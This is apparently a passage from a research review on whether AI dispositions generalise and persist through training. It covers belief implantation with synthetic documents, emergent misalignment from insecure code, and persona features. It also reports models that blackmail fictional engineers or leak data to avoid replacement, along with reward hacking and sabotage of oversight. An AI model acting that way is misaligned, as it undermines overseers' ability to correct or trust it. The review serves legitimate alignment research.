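The most dramatic losses of knowledge occurred in a much smaller model. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a network with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced how much it had forgotten by the end but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

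Zucchet and colleagues checked whether the model had only stopped retrieving the facts properly. They think the new associations corrupt the old ones, because the attention patterns used for retrieval stayed stable and a simple network with no attention layers showed much the same forgetting. This is an extreme case, since the new biographies had exactly the same form as the old ones and the network had learned nothing else. Still, the result shows that learning something first does not protect it if later training interferes with it strongly enough.

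None of these three studies applied Deeb and Roger's test, so some of the "forgotten" facts may still be recoverable. Kaplan and colleagues allow that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to recall a fact without erasing it.

### Facts learned after pretraining

Deeb and Roger also tested facts that the model had learned late. They invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model until it knew those years, and applied the same three unlearning methods. The recovery rate stayed high for the method that disrupts internal states but fell below 35 percent for the other two. Guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, and a model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31 percent after the same retraining. The two methods had therefore removed nearly everything the test could detect.

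Another of their experiments suggests that the test does work for invented birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. This left the stored facts in place, but accuracy fell to 35 percent. Retraining on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83 percent.

This is the most direct evidence that timing matters for facts, because both sets of content were factual and the facts learned later were easier to remove. But the two sets differed in more than timing, since the pretrained facts concerned real subjects that many texts discuss from different angles, while the birthdays were isolated and arbitrary. Deeb and Roger also had only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on the unlearning method.

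Models can sometimes hold a fact deeply even when they learn it late in training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply a model can come to hold a false belief. They generated 40,000 documents, such as textbook chapters and news articles, that treated a false claim as true. One such claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, on a mix of these documents and ordinary web pages.

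The resulting models used the false claims in tasks unlike the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They usually defended the claims over several rounds of debate, and kept most of them even after being warned that their training had included something false. Longer reasoning made little difference. Fine-tuning on paraphrases worked less well than on varied documents.

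The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Linear probes could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible falsehoods.

A fact learned late can generalize widely if the training documents are varied and the fact fits with what the model already knows. This is consistent with the trouble Højmark and colleagues had with their implausible invented facts. But Slocum and colleagues' main experiments did not train the models further, so they provide little evidence about retention. Guo and colleagues' science questions don't provide much either, because Llama already knew most of the answers.

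### Giving a model the same data earlier

A cleaner way to study timing is to keep the data the same and change when the model trains on them. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In their main example, they pretrained a model on web text, trained it on texts about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining.

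After all the models were trained on music until they stopped improving, they predicted music texts about equally well, regardless of how much music they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining predicted music texts better. A test right after the music training would have missed this difference in how well the models retained what they had learned.

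These models might have benefited just from training on more music, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which they trained every model on each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. Since the quantity of music was fixed, the difference in retention came from timing. Feng and colleagues conclude that splitting such data between pretraining and the music stage is best.

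Early exposure also improved retention when they replaced the music data with examples of instruction following, which is closer to a disposition. However, they ran the fixed-quantity comparison only for music, and they did not test refusals or other safety behaviour. They measured how well the models predicted text rather than how the models behaved, and the last stage was always supervised fine-tuning.

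They explain the effect with a simplified network that has two layers and no nonlinear steps. The strength of each feature in this network is the product of two weights, a and b. If the ideal strength is s, the error is (ab − s)², and training adjusts the weights in proportion to

b(ab − s) for a, and a(ab − s) for b

If both weights are 0, both adjustments are 0, so the feature never develops, however useful it would be. A network like this learns the strongest features in its data first and leaves weak or absent ones near 0. After pretraining without any music, it has no features specific to music, so it has to learn music by altering features it also uses for other text. Later training on chemistry alters those features again.

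Including a small amount of music data in pretraining can change this. Suppose a feature has strength 20 in the music data, and the network develops only features with a strength of at least 0.5 in its pretraining data. If music makes up 5 percent of those data, the feature's effective strength is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it develops. Chemistry texts don't activate the feature, so the chemistry stage doesn't change it. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, early exposure never increases forgetting.

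The theory requires that the later data not activate the specialized features. That may hold for music and chemistry, but it is less clear for refusals, because requests in the later data can look much like requests the model should refuse. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that early learning would give less protection in that case.

### The compression argument

Developers use far more data for pretraining than for safety training, and this could matter separately from timing. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the difference in quantity pulls models back towards their pretrained behaviour. Their argument relies on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. A token to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2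 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3.

Now suppose a model with limited capacity has to compress a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together. It saves most space overall by fitting the huge dataset well, because errors there recur more often. Ji and colleagues prove that if one adds a little data of a third kind, the fit to both original datasets changes, but the fit to the alignment data changes much faster. They express this as

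F ∝ |D_i| · ΔKL_i

|D_i| is the size of dataset i, ΔKL_i is the change in how far the model's distribution is from that dataset's, and F is the same for every dataset. This has the same form as the law for two springs joined end to end, where a given force stretches the weaker spring further. For example, *K2-Horizon* used about 46 times as many tokens for pretraining as for its last supervised step. If those were the only two datasets, the formula would predict that further training changes the fit to the smaller one about 46 times as much.

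The proof treats all three datasets as if the model compressed them together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Because it concerns quantity, it can't explain why Feng and colleagues' models retained more when they saw the same amount of music earlier. It also isn't specific to alignment, since the formula would predict that a small dataset of chemistry facts is just as fragile. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset still needs empirical support.

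Ji and colleagues found only partial support for the theory in their experiments. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models' safety dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was faster for versions of the small model TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more data, as the theory would suggest. But it was also faster for models that had trained on more safe answers, whereas the formula implies that behaviour learned from a larger alignment dataset should change less. Ji and colleagues say this is because these models had moved further from their pretrained behaviour and so had further to return.

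Training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior, so this experiment can't show that it has one. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. Later versions learned to imitate earlier versions' answers with less error than earlier versions had when imitating later ones. This held in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny, and the later versions' additional training could also explain the result.

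### Dispositions from pretraining

If early learning is more durable, developers might be able to make good behaviour last by teaching it before post-training. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on ordinary text plus synthetic stories, articles and papers about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of that model's data.

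They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being replaced. Before post-training, the model that had seen ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the one with the extra documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On questions about situations the documents were not written to cover, the rates were 40 and 6 percent. Filtering out most text about AI without adding anything reduced the rate less, from 45 to 31 percent.

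Much of this advantage survived post-training. Tice and colleagues trained both models on the same example conversations and preferences, including many about safety. When then prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with the advantage chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the other model. The paper also reports that such tendencies persist through benign fine-tuning.

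However, post-training can reverse the effect of early training data. A third model, trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it.

They also found that the documents didn't need to come especially early. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were included throughout. The model trained with the documents throughout also got about ten times as much of this material, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

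In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared early and late training more carefully. They wrote a constitution, a document of values for the model, and used another model to write short first-person reflections on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of the constitution. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining, but both learned to predict exactly the same set of tokens. Post-training then taught both to answer users in the same persona.

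At 3 billion parameters, the model that had seen the reflections from the beginning followed the constitution better. It also chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, where seeing the reflections only late made no difference. Its advantage over the late version in these dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in smaller models trained on less text.

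Early reflections had no such advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The late version resisted them at least as well. This matters because refusal is the disposition that most fine-tuning studies measure. Earlier timing helped one kind of disposition but not another, so earlier is not always better.

The early version started training on the reflections sooner, but they were also spread over a much longer period, while the late version trained on them close together, shortly before post-training. Minder and colleagues suspect that this recent exposure helped the late version resist jailbreaks. The benefits of the reflections also shrank when the answers used in post-training did not match the persona from pretraining.

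OpenAI's experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini and a more realistic final stage of training. After ordinary pretraining, one version trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third trained on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the documents.

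On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions still came out in the expected order after reasoning training, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests, the two versions trained on text about AIs behaved about equally well overall, and both did better than the third. Of these two, the version trained on text about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term interests, while the one trained on text about good behaviour did better on a test for blackmail. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score.

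| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | Stories and articles about AIs | First-person reflections on ordinary documents | A subset of Tice and colleagues' documents |
| When the model saw it | Throughout pretraining, or only near the end | Throughout pretraining, or only near the end | After pretraining |
| Later training | Example conversations and preferences, including safety | Example answers in the same persona, including safety | Reasoning training without safety examples |
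| Tests | Scenarios with two options | Multiple choice, moral dilemmas and jailbreaks | Scenarios with two options, chats and agent tasks |

These differences make it hard to say why the effect faded in OpenAI's realistic tests. Reasoning training may have overwritten some of it. But the same model still showed the effect on questions close to the documents, so it had not lost everything it learned from them. This looks more like a disposition that didn't generalize far than one the model lost. Reasoning training also improved behaviour on most of the chat tests, which may have left less room for the documents to improve it further.

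Tice and colleagues might have seen similar fading if they had tested their models as agents, but those models were not capable enough to be tested that way. OpenAI tried only fictional scenarios and did not try, for example, midtraining on a specification of how the model should behave. OpenAI also suggests that the documents may have worked mainly by making AI safety more prominent to the model, which would explain why documents about good and bad behaviour had similar effects in chat.

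The scenario questions may not measure a disposition. A model that has read thousands of documents about what AIs do may choose the good option because it has learned a fact about AIs. The difference between knowing that fact and having the disposition may not matter much for a model that acts by predicting what an AI assistant would do, but it could matter a great deal for one that has learned other habits through reinforcement learning.

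### How much timing and quantity explain

The timing and quantity of training probably explain a substantial part of why refusals are easier to lose than well-known facts. Feng and colleagues' comparison is the strongest evidence because it kept quantity fixed and changed only the timing. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that facts learned late can also be fragile, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that dispositions learned early can be fairly durable. We would not expect any of these results if facts lasted simply because they were facts.

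But nobody can yet say how large that part is, because the studies change models in different ways and measure the effects at different points. Unlearning trains a model directly against chosen facts, and Deeb and Roger then retrain it to see how much it recovers. Benign fine-tuning doesn't target refusals, and researchers usually measure the damage immediately. A recovery rate of 88 percent therefore can't be compared with a fall in refusals, since the unlearned facts would also look lost if they were measured before retraining.

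Timing and quantity also fail to explain some of the evidence. Kaplan and colleagues' model lost well-established facts from pretraining when it learned similar new ones, but hardly any when the new facts were dissimilar. The content of later training can therefore matter as much as when the model learned the original material.

The evidence that timing matters is weaker for new inputs. The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models after post-training still affected a wide range of tasks, whereas the documents that OpenAI's experiment introduced before post-training had little consistent effect far from their own subject matter. Variety and fit with existing knowledge seem to matter more for such inputs than early training does.

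Bushnaq's premises imply that moving the same safety data earlier in training should change little. Minder and colleagues' results on jailbreaks fit that prediction, but their results on moral dilemmas count against it. Even so, earlier training could make a badly chosen value last longer as easily as it could a good one.

A better experiment would teach a model new facts and new dispositions from equally many and equally varied examples, with half of the facts and half of the dispositions taught in pretraining and the rest afterwards. Researchers would then fine-tune the model on ordinary data and measure what it does and what a little retraining can recover. The ordinary data would need to resemble all the taught facts and dispositions equally closely, because otherwise a difference in interference could be mistaken for a difference between facts and dispositions.

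## Whether shared knowledge carries dispositions into new situations

If the persona selection argument is right, a disposition can carry over to any situation in which the model knows how the relevant character would act. But a disposition that carries over widely may still not be the one the developers wanted, as with the CoinRun agents' habit of running right.

If good behaviour carries over to new situations, that counts against a gap between dynamics and objective generalization. If bad behaviour carries over, the problem remains but arises earlier, when training selects the disposition.

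### Bad behaviour from insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and later in *Nature* (2026), that the model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of such answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

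In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. The two datasets differed in what they implied about whoever was writing the code.

Persona selection explains this. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.001 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would put a security flaw into ordinary code with probability 0.5, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident with probability 0.05. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three examples raise its probability to about 50 percent. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change.

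Training on insecure code may simply change the network in ways that happen to affect unrelated behaviour, a more mundane explanation that Nadaf calls accumulation. The control counts against this, because nearly identical text should have nearly identical side effects.

However, the control did not work as well in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on the two datasets, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational framing. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational framing.

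### A persona that was there before fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect as with insecure code by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o with no safety training also became broadly misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning weakening trained refusals.

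Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini. A reward is only a number, so it contains much less information about how to behave than an example answer does. Wang and colleagues infer from this that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

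To find this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, tested 1,000 candidates, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They call the most powerful one the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

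The effect was weaker with more realistic data. Text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. It also took only 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

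Nadaf tested whether broad misalignment depends on a structure that exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5 14B process the same answer after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in internal states reflected how the model represented the speaker. He did this in four subject areas, and the main directions of difference overlapped across them far more than chance would predict.

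Together these directions form a subspace, and one can remove it from an internal state h by projection:

h_new = h − V Vᵀ h

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the projection leaves (0, 4). Nadaf applied this projection at every step of fine-tuning on bad data, so the model had to learn without the persona subspace.

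| Intervention on Qwen2.5 14B | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7 |
| The same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5 |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0 |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at a high dose | 45.4 |

This is good evidence that the bad disposition spreads through something the model already represents. But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The model's score for following the bad training data fell from 0.902 to 0, so the intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace after fine-tuning instead, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

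The results also come from a single model that had already been post-trained, so they don't show that the subspace came from pretraining. The persona account also predicts that, if bad examples are evidence about a character, the same amount of bad data should be stronger evidence when it covers several subjects. Support for this was mixed. Spreading the data over four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers more than expected from Nadaf's comparisons. But on a measure that also counted changes in the probability of good answers, the extra effect was negative in one comparison and positive in the other.

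### What the model still knows

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested in four model families whether emergent misalignment could be a side effect of general damage to the model. Training on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's alignment score from 93 to 42 out of 100, and the other three models lost between 25 and 35 points. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable loss on a sample of 228 questions from the MMLU knowledge test.

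One kind of knowledge did get worse, though. Costa and Vicente asked the models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different characters. GPT-4o originally chose the most extreme ratings 19 percent of the time. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and to 48 percent after training on secure code. Answers given as the same character also became less consistent. The researchers conclude that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to represent different characters, as well as shifting the Assistant towards a worse one. If so, fine-tuning can change what the model knows about people as well as which character it plays.

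A model's knowledge can also affect which disposition it learns. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Models trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent for the worst errors. The models gave the kind of wrong answers they were trained on, but still assigned higher probability to the true answer in multiple-choice questions.

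In these experiments, the worst answers were both the hardest to believe and the most obviously bad, so either property could have caused the misalignment. A second experiment separates the two better. The researchers took 12 facts that the model knew and generated two datasets of training answers that stated the opposite. For one, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They then removed these instructions and trained on the questions and answers alone.

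The coherent false world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Models were more misaligned if, according to a probe, they still represented the true fact as true. Without one outlier, a claim about Pluto, the correlation between this remaining belief and misalignment was 0.96 for the models trained simply to assert the claims.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model states and what it believes. The misalignment is also consistent with persona selection, because training on an answer the model believes teaches it about the world, while training on an answer it disbelieves suggests that the Assistant says false things. On either account, a model that knew less would become less misaligned when trained on the same data.

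But the two datasets differed in wording as well as in how much the model believed them, so the experiment doesn't prove that belief is the cause. The two datasets scored about the same on tests of eight personality traits, including dishonesty and evil, although one did more harm. Either persona selection doesn't fully explain this result or these tests measure persona poorly.

### The same examples, two different values

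The experiments on bad data show how far a disposition can spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which disposition spreads. After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

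In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to valuing affordable things, the other to valuing American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data didn't mention any of these subjects. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese data showed the values less strongly, so the documents alone don't explain the result.

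The persona selection formula also applies here, with values in place of characters. Suppose the documents make affordability 20 times as probable as patriotism. If both values predict the cheese answers equally well, affordability is still 20 times as probable after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also makes both values more probable relative to the Assistant having no such preferences, which would explain why the documents and the cheese conversations worked best together.

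Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In their test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. This setting was very different from the fine-tuning examples, which were single questions and answers in a chat.

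| Average rate of misaligned actions (%) | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68 | 54 |
| Chat examples that include reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then chat examples | 5 | 7 |

With the documents, Qwen2.5 also needed only about a fortieth as many chat examples in fine-tuning to reach the same result. But on Qwen3, ordinary fine-tuning caught up with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. This test can't show whether the documents would still help after very large amounts of reasoning training.

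The change of setting was also smaller than it first appears. Li and colleagues wrote this spec to address self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the motives behind the misbehaviour in the test. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The models learned about the relevant problem before the test, though not through examples of agents facing it. This may be one reason the documents helped more consistently than the general stories about well-behaved AIs in OpenAI's midtraining test.

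They also compared a spec that listed five rules with versions that added explanations or more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misalignment. Qwen2.5 twisted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases with only the five rules, 12 percent with the more detailed rules, and 2 percent with the explanations. On this measure, explaining the rules helped the model apply them in a new situation.

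### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for Anthropic's own models. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. That training had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but the good behaviour didn't carry over reliably when models acted as agents.

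Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 percent. When they trained it on new responses in which the assistant reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger dataset of this kind reduced it to about 1 percent.

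A very different dataset worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and faces no threat of replacement in these conversations, yet training on them reduced blackmail and sabotage when it later acted as an agent. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without this step the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent.

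The advice data also improved behaviour on a broader automated assessment more than the data resembling the test did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training close to a test can therefore hide a problem by improving the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

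In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. This supports the idea that a model can use a description of a character to decide what to do. But the link between the model and that character is incomplete. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and even Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what it thinks than when asked what Claude thinks.

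### Rewarding good traits

Good behaviour can spread through reinforcement learning as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour than a model trained on the usual data with the same amount of computing power, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on three.

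In a stricter experiment, all the new conversations were about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, including one that measures whether it cheats on impossible coding tasks, where its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because good behaviour in one subject led to good behaviour in others.

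The conversations alone don't explain the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement on ten representative tests when they used the original mixture of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. Refusals don't fully explain it either. The model trained on good traits refused 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

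It also did at least as well on tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions, so its conduct improved without a loss of capability.

The new behavior may also be harder to remove. After the researchers trained the model to give bad medical advice, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had no reinforcement learning at all. This comparison did not include a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which might have provided some of the same protection.

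It is unclear how far this success extends, since only one of the three models that Samyani and Jozdien tested improved much. Good traits also don't always occur together. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models across many alignment tests, the average correlation between tests was only about 0.11. Models seem to share some general tendency to behave well, but a good score on one test is a weak predictor of scores on most others.

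### Alignment training in practice

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He says that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey was explaining why his team has turned from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to safety problems in current models, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He also worries that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes bad behaviour harder to detect and explain.

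Lindsey's judgement deserves weight because he sees how this training works in practice, and because he co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model* and is not hostile to the idea that characters can generalize. But it is a general judgement, not a measurement of how often training fails. It is also compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training carry over well and others barely do. Still, Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic had used their methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, and Lindsey wrote seven months after they published, so those methods had not solved the problem.

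Unwanted traits can spread even when developers try to keep them out. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering out training examples that show bad behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini, after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, that sometimes chose blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the blackmail largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. They could not identify what in the remaining data passed it on.

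### Which results count against the gap

| Result | Did the disposition spread? | Was it the intended one? | What it means for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code and bad advice | Yes | No | Moves the problem to the choice of disposition |
| Answers the model disbelieves | Yes | No | Moves the problem to the choice of disposition |
| Cheese preferences | Yes | Yes, because documents settled which value to learn | Counts against it, but shows that examples can leave the choice open |
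| Spec documents and agents | Yes | Yes | Counts against it |
| Safety scenarios resembling the test | Very little | Yes | Fits it |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | Yes | Yes | Counts against it |
| Rewards for good traits | Mostly | Yes | Counts against it |
| Lindsey's judgement | Often not | Yes | Fits it |

The results that count against the gap show that good dispositions can generalize far beyond their training data. But hardly any of these studies tested dispositions and knowledge on the same new inputs, so they don't show that dispositions generalize as far as knowledge does. Jagadeesh and colleagues did measure capabilities, but on separate tests, mostly in subjects where the model already had plenty of training.

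The successes also depended on the researchers knowing which disposition to teach. Li and colleagues had two values in mind and wrote documents for each. A developer training a model on thousands of tasks has no complete list of the dispositions that would earn high rewards, and some of them, such as pleasing the grader, may fit the rewards better than the intended one. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Developers would also have to make the rewards consistent with the behaviour they want.
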